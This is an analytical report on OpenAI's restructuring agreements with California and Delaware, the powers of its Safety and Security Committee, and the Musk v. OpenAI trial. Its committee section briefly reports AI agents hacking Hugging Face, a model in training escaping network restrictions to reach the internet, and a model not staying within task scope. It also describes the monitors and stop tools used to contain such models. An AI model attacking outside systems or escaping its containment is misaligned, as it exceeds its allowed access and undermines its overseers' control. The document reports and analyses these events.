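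Under OpenAI Group's certificate, directors may consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", instead of balancing interests as a public benefit corporation's directors usually do. This rule relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which lets a company's certificate change how its board exercises its powers. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can also require safety measures and halt model releases.

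The memorandum does not define "safety and security". Not For Private Gain called the rule critical but regretted that it did not explicitly cover other conflicts between money and mission, such as those over lobbying. The definition would matter if an executive diverted the company's resources to his own trading firm. If he had given the firm an unreleased model, the directors might have to treat the matter as one of security and ignore any commercial reason to keep him. If he had only borrowed engineers, they could probably weigh his value to the business.

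### Access, independence and reporting

The memorandum also requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, without charge, the staff, research, models and other technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Any sharing of research has to preserve the value of the intellectual property. The company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's consent. In principle, this would let the Foundation borrow engineers who can read a computing cluster's records, which state charity offices lack the skill to do.

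A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that, in the board's own opinion, could compromise their judgement. Only independent directors may sit on its Audit & Risk, Compensation, and Nominating & Governance committees, and OpenAI must have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies. These are the conditions most relevant to an executive who secretly enriches himself, because a conflict policy can require him to disclose his outside firm and an audit committee can ask who has used the chips.

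OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of public benefit corporations. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet lawyers from the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior OpenAI Group staff must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. The two sides agree on an agenda before each meeting. The meetings let the office ask questions before it has grounds for a subpoena, but an executive hiding a diversion of charitable assets would not put it on the agenda, and his colleagues might not know about it.

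Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give this training, so an employee of the business helps explain to the charity's directors when they should put the charity ahead of the business.

### Notice without a veto

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

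- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the company's mission in its Delaware charter
- an amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the rights of Class N stock
- the move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

Notice gives the attorney general time to object to a change but no power to refuse it. The memorandum mentions the cost of "making the determination" on a proposed change, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to wait for a determination or obey it. To stop a change, the office would need a court order before the 21 days ran out. Three weeks could be enough. In the Hershey case, the judge issued the order 12 days after Pennsylvania's attorney general asked for an injunction, though it helped that the plan was public and the trust was already under court supervision.

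California has some protection against a rushed notice. A notice counts as filed only when it contains all the material facts, so an incomplete one doesn't start the 21 days. The attorney general can request more information and hire experts to review the change, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs.

The list of four changes does not include the Foundation giving up its Class N stock, though California could argue that this would be a change of control. It also does not cover a sale or gift of the Foundation's ordinary shares, its most valuable charitable asset. This second gap became a practical issue in July 2026, when Forbes reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government a 5 percent stake. In a review of the agreements' first year, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI had not clarified whether the shares might come from the Foundation.

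Any dispute over the memorandum goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and provides for no independent monitor, such as the one HCA accepted when it bought Mission Hospital. If OpenAI failed to publish its annual report, for example, California could ask the court to order publication, but OpenAI would owe no fixed sum for the delay. California could also cite a breach as evidence that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duties.

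California avoided one weakness of the Mission Hospital deal by signing the agreement itself, but the only other party is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. A lawyer employed by one of the Foundation's operating subsidiaries signed on its behalf. Many of the promises concern what OpenAI Group will do, so if the company broke one, California's most natural course would be to sue the Foundation for failing to make its subsidiary comply. Both parties must agree in writing to end the memorandum. A later attorney general could still agree to release OpenAI, as Pennsylvania's did with Hershey's trustees, and a member of the public would probably have no standing to object.

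California's promise not to oppose the recapitalization depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told it. The promise was also based on the assumptions that OpenAI had left out no material fact and that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. The attorney general's office reserved all its other rights, which matters to the critics who later asked the states to reopen the deal.

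### How Delaware's statement differs

Delaware's *Statement of No Objection* contains almost the same commitments as California's document. Not For Private Gain compared the two texts paragraph by paragraph. Only California's includes a promise to keep both headquarters in the state, an acknowledgement that the nonprofit holds charitable assets there for the benefit of Californians, and a commitment to give advance notice of a move. The rule on safety decisions applies to the "PBC directors" (those of OpenAI Group) in Delaware's version and to the "PBC Board" in California's, which is unlikely to make a practical difference.

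The difference in legal form may matter more. California has a contract with two signatures and a named court. Delaware's document is titled as a statement of the attorney general's position, so if OpenAI breached it, Jennings would more naturally sue the Foundation's directors for breach of duty than claim under a contract. She is well placed to do so because Delaware law governs those duties.

The table below gives the paragraph numbers in each document and what was publicly known about compliance in September 2026. Most of it comes from Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring but marked several conditions as met.

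| Condition | California | Delaware | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters stay in California | 1 | None | OpenAI remains in San Francisco |
| Foundation appoints and can remove directors | 2 | 1 | Foundation still holds Class N stock |
| Only the mission counts on safety | 8 | 6 | Rule is in the certificate; critics doubt that OpenAI follows it |
| Free access to staff and technology | 13 | 11 | Agreement not public |
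| Second director only on the Foundation's board | 14 | 12 | Paul Christiano joined in September |
| Majority of independent directors | 15 | 13 | Altman is the only employee, but several others have business ties to OpenAI |
| Three committees of independent directors | 16 | 14 | No public confirmation |
| Annual public report | 17 | 15 | None by early September; first due in late October |
| Regular meetings with the attorney general | 18 | 16 | Nothing public |
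| 21 days' notice of major changes | 19 | 17 | No known event that required notice |
| Annual training for directors on both boards | 21 | 19 | No public confirmation |

Much of the last column is blank or uncertain because, under the agreements, information goes mainly to the two attorneys general, who may know much more than the public does.

### The second independent seat

When the deal closed, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was the only Foundation director without a seat on OpenAI Group's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to add a second such director. In July 2026 it appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*), so neither meets this requirement.

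In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board. He also sits on the Foundation's safety committee and attends OpenAI Group's board as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining.

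His appointment satisfies Delaware's condition, as the state summarised it, that at least two Foundation directors not serve on the company's board. California's slightly different wording requires that "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means a director in October 2025, a newcomer doesn't count, and one of the people then on both boards should have given up the seat at OpenAI Group. The more natural reading is that California wanted a second director without divided duties, and the state does not appear to have complained.

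Unless other directors have left, two of the Foundation's eleven directors now serve only the Foundation, so the other nine can outvote them. These two could still help an attorney general because they can follow what happens at OpenAI Group's board without owing the company a director's duties, and they could alert the state if their colleagues ignored misconduct.

### What the charity gave up and what it received

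Critics' main financial objection is that OpenAI abolished its profit caps. In a hypothetical case with a cap of 50 times the investment, an investor who put in $1 billion would keep all of a stake that grew to $40 billion. If the stake grew to $200 billion, $150 billion would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's right to profits above the cap was therefore worth little unless OpenAI became enormously valuable, whereas an ordinary shareholding is worth something at any valuation.

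The nonprofit reportedly had an equity stake of only about 2 percent in 2023, along with its right to profits above the caps. In October 2025 it received 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft received 27 percent. The nonprofit also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise over 15 years would require growth of about 17 percent a year and, if no new shares were issued, would make the company worth around $5 trillion.

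Not For Private Gain argued that the public probably lost in the exchange, because OpenAI's mission concerns the arrival of AGI, and if AGI arrives, the old claim might have been worth far more than a quarter of the company. The group also worried that the warrant would reward the Foundation for rapid growth when caution might better serve the public. Public Citizen had earlier urged both states to reject a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.

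The attorneys general could answer that they obtained much more than the $30 billion under discussion in January 2025. Jennings named fair financial treatment of the nonprofit as one of three aims of her review, and the investment bank Moelis advised her on it. OpenAI argued that the equity and the warrant positioned the Foundation to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success". But OpenAI has disclosed neither the terms of the old caps nor the number of shares the warrant would bring, and neither state appears to have published its financial analysis. Outsiders can see that the final terms were better than the first reported offer, but not whether the charity got a fair price for the rights it gave up.

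In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3 percent but rose in value to about $190 billion. That month the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, roughly half a percent of the stake's value. Private foundations must generally pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year.

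The nonprofit also lost the right it had reserved to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now cover AGI, so the nonprofit can no longer rely on that right to keep AGI off the market. It would instead have to use its powers over safety or replace the company's directors.

### Nine directors on both boards

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the company follow its values. He overlooked the board's attempt to do so in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. But that attempt failed within days, which supports his wider point that legal control may not be enough.

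The overlap between the boards makes the problem worse. In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so most of the people who would vote on removing the company's directors were company directors themselves. Not For Private Gain pointed out that if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company, their powers would protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft and do little for the charity.

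Six of those nine had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman had invested in companies that supply OpenAI or work with it. Taylor ran Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo ran Quora, whose chatbot platform is a large customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm was a partner in a $30 billion data-centre fund, and Vélez and Vince ran banks that use OpenAI's products. These ties don't prove that any director acted improperly, and a board that knows the industry has some advantages. But they may make directors slow to confront an executive whose work brings in revenue.

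The attorneys general relied partly on their own vigilance. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings told the Financial Times that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom" to benefit the public. The conditions give these statements some support, because the states can now ask about specific promises as well as general duties. Even Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, but it maintained that the restructuring as a whole ran against OpenAI's charitable mission.

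### The word "safely"

The mission's wording has legal weight because OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. In February 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI had changed the description of its mission in its annual tax filings six times in nine years, and had dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. Critics saw the omission as a sign that the company had changed its priorities to suit investors.

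The California memorandum fixes the nonprofit's mission as the certificate of incorporation stated it in October 2025 and requires OpenAI Group to have the same mission. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, this mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". Not For Private Gain agreed that OpenAI had announced no change to the mission since the restructuring, but complained that the company sometimes describes its purpose as building AGI. Such descriptions do not determine the nonprofit's legal purpose. If its purpose were to build AGI, OpenAI would always have a reason to keep going, even if humanity would be better off if it stopped.

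The agreements also require OpenAI Group to publish the OpenAI Charter, a separate statement of principles that includes long-term safety. In the Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". But OpenAI did not write the promise into the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain thought it would need to be there to be legally binding. The California memorandum refers to the Charter as published on OpenAI's website, and a change to that text is not one of the four events that require notice.

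## What OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can and cannot stop

Under the October 2025 agreements, OpenAI Group's managers run OpenAI, but the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule them on safety. The committee matters to an attorney general because it can act without a judge. If an executive misused a dangerous model, the committee could in principle order a stop the same day, while a state would need days or weeks to get an interim order. On paper, the committee has strong authority over public releases, but its authority inside the company, where such misuse would take place, is much less certain.

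### Where its powers come from

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024 to advise it. Sam Altman was a member, even though he was the chief executive responsible for the projects it would assess (OpenAI, 2024). On 15 September 2024 the board changed the committee's terms by unanimous written consent, without a meeting. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left the committee and that it gained the power to delay launches.

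A consent of this kind governs the nonprofit's own board. This was enough while the nonprofit managed the business directly. Since the recapitalization, OpenAI Group has had its own board and officers, and a committee of another corporation cannot simply give them orders. The committee's authority over the company therefore rests on several documents.

| Source | What it provides | Public text |
|---|---|---|
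| Foundation board's written consent, September 2024 | Oversight of safety and security practices across OpenAI | One clause, quoted in the California memorandum |
| Contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group | A right to approve OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security | Apparently none, but California's attorney general receives a copy |
| OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation | A rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, including the committee's | Yes |
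| California memorandum and Delaware statement | Power to require safety measures and halt releases; chair's right to attend OpenAI Group's board | Yes |

The contract matters most because it binds the company itself. Under the memorandum, the company must give the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". An approval right normally blocks a release until the committee agrees, whereas a power to halt lets a release proceed unless the committee intervenes. But the reference to current practice could narrow the right. OpenAI wrote in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases, and that the committee could delay a release "along with the full board". OpenAI Group could therefore argue that the approval right covers only major releases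 and that the committee shares it with the other directors. California could reply that a later paragraph of the memorandum gives the committee alone the power to require safety measures.

Under that later paragraph, the committee is also not bound by the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. The committee can require more safeguards, or halt a release, even if a model falls below these levels or already has the safeguards they call for.

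The mission-only rule for safety decisions also binds committee members, which gives an attorney general a basis for enforcement. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the states could intervene if the committee, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. But to win, a state would need evidence of those reasons, which would be in a private committee's minutes.

The Foundation must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice for a change of control but sets no minimum period for this notice, so one sent the evening before might comply. The Foundation also has no duty to pay for the state's experts to study such a change, because that duty covers only the 21-day notices. OpenAI must send any amendment to the contract "promptly", which could mean after signing, although an amendment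 that weakened the approval right would presumably require advance notice too.

### Members, staff and sources of information

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since September 2024. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Fortune (2025) still described a panel of four in November 2025. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Paul Christiano, who worked on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021, joined in September 2026. If nobody has left, the committee has five members, though OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed the full list since then.

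On that assumption, three of the committee's five members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, would sit on both the Foundation's board and the board of the company they oversee. Only Kolter and Christiano serve the Foundation alone. The committee's voting rules are not public, but if it decides by simple majority, the other three could outvote them.

The agreements don't specify how members join or leave. Delaware law generally lets a board choose which directors sit on its committees and later replace them, so the Foundation's board presumably controls the membership. The memorandum restricts only the chair, who must be a Foundation director without a seat on OpenAI Group's board. It named Kolter as chair at closing but did not guarantee that he would stay. The board could replace him with Christiano or a newly appointed director without violating the condition's wording. It could also replace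 any other member without notifying California, since a change of members is arguably not a change to the committee's "authority". Delaware's attorney general might have a stronger claim to notice, because the Delaware Department of Justice described its right as advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

The committee does not appear to have its own staff. It relies on briefings from company leaders, regular reports on current and future models, reports of monitoring after release, and contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams, which managers hire. Altman himself announced the appointment of a new head of preparedness in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations.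 The committee oversees the result, so it ordinarily reviews decisions that management has already made.

As chair, Kolter may also attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He receives whatever the company regularly sends its directors, plus anything else it shares with them about safety and security. The committee could ask, through the Foundation, to borrow company employees, though nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether it ever has. Not For Private Gain argued that the committee would have to be well resourced to use its approval rights effectively.

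Employees can also go to the committee directly, but recent events may have made them less willing. In October 2026, about a week after OpenAI fired them, the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote to the committee and two other oversight groups. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise safety concerns. They denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the rules in place at the time when working with outside evaluators. This is their side of a dispute over confidentiality. But even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them, a committee without its own staff learns less when employees grow more cautious about whom they talk to.

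### The committee and the diverting executive

The public documents define the committee's role in terms of model development, deployment and release. This wording was not meant to address theft, and how far it applies depends on whether the executive gives his trading firm a model, chips or engineers' time.

The committee's power over releases probably covers handing the model to an outside firm. That is a release in the ordinary sense, and it skips every safety test that a public launch would go through. The executive's lawyers could argue that "release" means a product launch and that the committee reviews the company's processes, not an individual executive's dealings. That argument seems weak if the model is dangerous. The committee could order the company to cut off the firm's access as a safety measure, whether or not the transfer counts as a release.

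He might instead keep the model inside the lab and use it to plan his firm's trades. The argument that the committee has authority over this use relies on OpenAI's own terms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats "internal deployment" as a separate stage between research and public release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on a model released that month, has a separate section on it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 extends the company's definition of systemic risk to the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its most advanced models. If staff use counts as deployment, the committee oversees it. Since the committee may require measures "up to and including" halting a release, it can presumably also order milder ones, such as restricting who may run a model.

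The argument against the committee's power to intervene is that it oversees safety and security, and a model that helps a man trade shares may endanger nobody. His offence is enriching himself with charitable assets, which is a matter for OpenAI Group's Audit & Risk Committee and its conflict-of-interest policy. Kolter told The Associated Press that his panel dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", a broad description that still does not cover fraud. The better view is that the committee could act if the private use avoided safeguards that the model required, but would have trouble justifying an order otherwise.

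The committee's case for intervening is weakest for computing power, which the agreements do not mention in connection with it. If the firm used the chips to train its own model, the committee could call that model development and order a stop. OpenAI itself treated stopping computing jobs as a safety measure in August 2026. If the firm ran market simulations instead, the loss would be financial, and the committee would have no obvious ground to intervene.

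The committee has clearer authority over a model's weights, the numerical values that training produces, because protecting them is a core security task. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere. In 2024 the committee's review led OpenAI to plan tighter internal limits on information and more security staff. The committee could plausibly demand strict limits on who may copy the weights, or a record of everyone who has. But once the executive has moved a copy to his firm's computers, no order to OpenAI Group will bring it back, and the attorney general or the company would have to sue the firm.

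An executive who withholds information undermines all of these powers. Kolter has a right to receive what OpenAI Group shares with its board, which doesn't include information an executive keeps from the board. The right to borrow staff would help only after somebody suspected a problem and knew what to ask.

OpenAI's monitoring might raise that suspicion by accident. The company now monitors its most advanced training runs and evaluations, as well as employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Automated reviewers read a model's reasoning and tool use, and alert staff when the model drifts from what developers intended. In September the system flagged an escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the system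 looks for models that disobey, so it would detect little if a model faithfully carried out a dishonest executive's instructions. The alerts also go first to company employees, some of whom might report to that executive.

If the committee learned of the diversion, it could order protective measures, but the public documents give it no power to dismiss anyone. OpenAI Group's board would have to remove the executive. If that board refused, the Foundation could replace its directors. The committee has no remedy for the engineers working on his firm's business unless their work creates a safety risk.

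### Who decided the pauses and releases of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI made the kind of decisions the committee exists to oversee, beginning after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had Critical cyber capabilities, and paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. On 18 August it disclosed a wider pause on work in which models could run code or reach the internet. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

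Explaining the August decisions, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, said staff would be unable to continue their workloads for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Company officials later told reporters that the largest run had restarted on 28 August, after development had been paused for about two weeks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

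The same pattern held when OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated Astra the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity. That day Glaese told reporters how OpenAI would limit the strongest cyber tools, including by stopping flagged tasks partway through, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI began the release two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called GPT-6 Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed."

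On 20 September a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post. Later that month the company shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said this was because the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks, and the company did not say whether internal testing would continue, according to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Employees may still have had access to the model, and an executive seeking to divert it would need only that access.

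Nothing made public shows whether the committee ordered, approved or only heard about any of these steps. In its November post, OpenAI used "we" for the decisions to pause training and hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which leaves unclear whether managers or directors made them. The same post describes the committee as overseeing decisions about risk, which the internal advisory group may review first. OpenAI does not appear to have published a committee vote, minutes or a dissent on any of the 2026 decisions.

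Management most likely made the decisions and the committee oversaw them, since the *Preparedness Framework* divides the work that way. The release of Astra is a partial exception. If the contract gives the committee the approval right that the memorandum describes, the committee must have approved the release or at least chosen not to block it. The planned rewrite of the framework, announced in August, should also involve the committee, because in 2024 OpenAI said its safety framework would need the committee's approval.

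In November, OpenAI made stopping AI workloads easier by introducing Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop them. ITHome reported that Control Room cuts off further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. If the committee could give that instruction itself, it would have a practical way to halt a diversion of chips, but as far as the public knows, only company staff can give it.

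### A real brake, or one the company controls

Supporters can point out that the arrangement is unusual, since most companies have no outside body that can stop a product their own rules would permit. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. The absence of a public veto is weak evidence that the committee is ineffective. Managers who need its approval have a reason to fix or withdraw a doubtful model before presenting it, so an effective committee might rarely have to refuse. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with such influence, but equally consistent with managers acting alone.

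Critics doubt the committee's independence. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that it needed more distance from the company and that he hoped for a body that did not feel "any pull toward profits". Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation's warrant could also bias the committee's decisions about releasing models. Bartlett reserved judgement until he could see who sat on the committee and how active it was. In 2026, a California coalition petitioned Bonta to check whether the Foundation's governance provides independent oversight, according to an announcement published by the Economic Security Project.

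The critics have the stronger case on information, because the committee depends on management for nearly everything it knows, and the diverting executive is part of management. The evidence on the committee's willingness to act is mixed. Most members probably owe duties to the company as well, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board learned that staff and investors could reverse a decision it was entitled to make. But Christiano joined while publicly estimating a 15 percent risk over three years of a catastrophic loss of control of AI. He is unlikely to treat the job as a formality, and he wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took the danger.

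Christiano also proposed that outsiders judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet judge the committee this way because they cannot see what it decided. The attorneys general are better placed to do so. California already has a right to the contract, and either office could ask for the committee's minutes from August and September 2026 at its regular meetings, then subpoena them if OpenAI refused. Those minutes would show whether the committee received its information before or after the company acted.

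## Musk v. OpenAI and the petitions to reopen the agreement

The October 2025 agreements give the two attorneys general ways to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose, but give none to the public. Elon Musk tried to enforce that purpose himself. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so no court has decided whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust.

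### How a donor got to trial

Donors usually have no say over their gifts, so Musk argued that his roughly $38 million had created a charitable trust, on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. In its motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) replied that Musk had given the money for its general purposes, that such a gift does not create a trust, and that he had no standing to enforce one.

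In December 2024 Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI's planned conversion until trial. She refused in March 2025 because it was a "toss-up" whether a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. If the donations had created one, she said, "the balance of equities would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", Fortune reported, meaning that it would have been fairer to make OpenAI wait. An attorney general asking for the same order would not have needed to prove that a donor had attached conditions, because the office can enforce a charity's own stated purpose.

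Gonzalez Rogers offered to try the trust claim early, in autumn 2025. The trial did not open until April 2026, six months after OpenAI completed its revised restructuring.

Musk did better on standing. Gonzalez Rogers held that he could sue both as the trust's settlor (the person who created it) and because he had a special interest in it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She relied on the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the common law that courts often follow. Under the 1959 edition, a settlor could not enforce a charitable trust merely by being its settlor, but the current edition lists settlors among the people who can. OpenAI objected that California's courts had not adopted this change. She answered that those courts treat the current edition as an update of the one *Holt* relied on.

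Gonzalez Rogers also cited a 2005 California case about a donor who had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The court let the donor sue when the university failed to appoint anyone qualified. That donor had set specific terms, whereas Musk relied largely on emails and his own testimony. She left for trial the question of whether he had attached any conditions. Her ruling was therefore generous to donors, and California courts are free to disagree with a federal trial judge about state law.

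One footnote in the order could matter more to future enforcement than Musk's own standing. OpenAI argued that section 5142 of the California Corporations Code, which lists who may sue for breach of a charitable trust, did not apply to a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets, run its main activities and allegedly breached its duties in California. If other courts follow her, a single dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation could sue under section 5142, whereas Delaware law does not clearly allow a single director to sue.

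### California declines to lend its name

Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who worked for him, also applied to California's attorney general to become relators, which would have let them sue with the state's authority. The office refused on 14 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), which the company filed in court the next day.

In the refusal letter, supervising deputy attorney general Caitlin Noble wrote that the request did not serve the public interest of Californians and that it appeared "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use", according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). She added that a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome.

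Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. His lawyer replied that Musk did not want to buy it if the nonprofit structure stayed as it was (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyers then told the federal court that they considered California's refusal to join the suit preliminary and might challenge it (Harrison, 2025, *Musk may challenge California on any decision not to join suit*). In June, Noble wrote that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" (MLex, 2025, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*).

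Noble had good reason to be wary, because a bidder for a charity's assets could use a lawsuit in the state's name to push the price down or force a sale. But the same test excludes many of the people who could afford such a case. A donor with nothing to gain would be unlikely to pay, as Musk did, for years of litigation against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to both attorneys general asking them to investigate Musk's efforts to "undermine" the agreements, according to a news report reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2026). Neither office appears to have announced an investigation.

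### The trial

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The jury considered claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk also accused Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, of knowingly aiding the breach. He wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the court to undo the for-profit structure, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Because the money would have gone to the charity, he was asking for much the same relief an attorney general might seek.

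Musk's lawyers argued that the founders had emptied the nonprofit. After creating a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees into it, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

The lawyers also used Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. The notes are evidence of his motives at the time, but they do not show that the nonprofit was underpaid for what it gave up.

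OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit arm and left because his co-founders would not give him control. They said his gifts came without conditions and that he sued to damage a competitor. They also pointed to the Foundation's stake in the company, then worth about $200 billion.

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours on 18 May. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, finding unanimously that Musk had brought his claims too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the case from the bench, including the claim against Microsoft. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), she said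 that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that a short written ruling would follow.

### The three-year limit

Musk's trust claim had a three-year time limit. Under California's discovery rule, the period starts only when the plaintiff learns of the wrong or should have learned of it. Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so this claim would fail if he had learned of the wrong, or should have, before August 2021. The unjust enrichment claim had a two-year limit, so its cut-off was August 2022. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives a third cut-off, November 2021, presumably for the claim against Microsoft.

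Musk's own statements helped OpenAI. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". Altman had sent him a draft of the terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and kept important details from him, including a profit cap set above $250 billion. He said he understood what had happened only when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in January 2023.

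The judge thought a reasonable jury could accept either account, so the question went to trial. The outcome shows how hard it is to sue over a gradual diversion, because a plaintiff who sues at the first step may have little proof, and waiting for more may make the suit too late.

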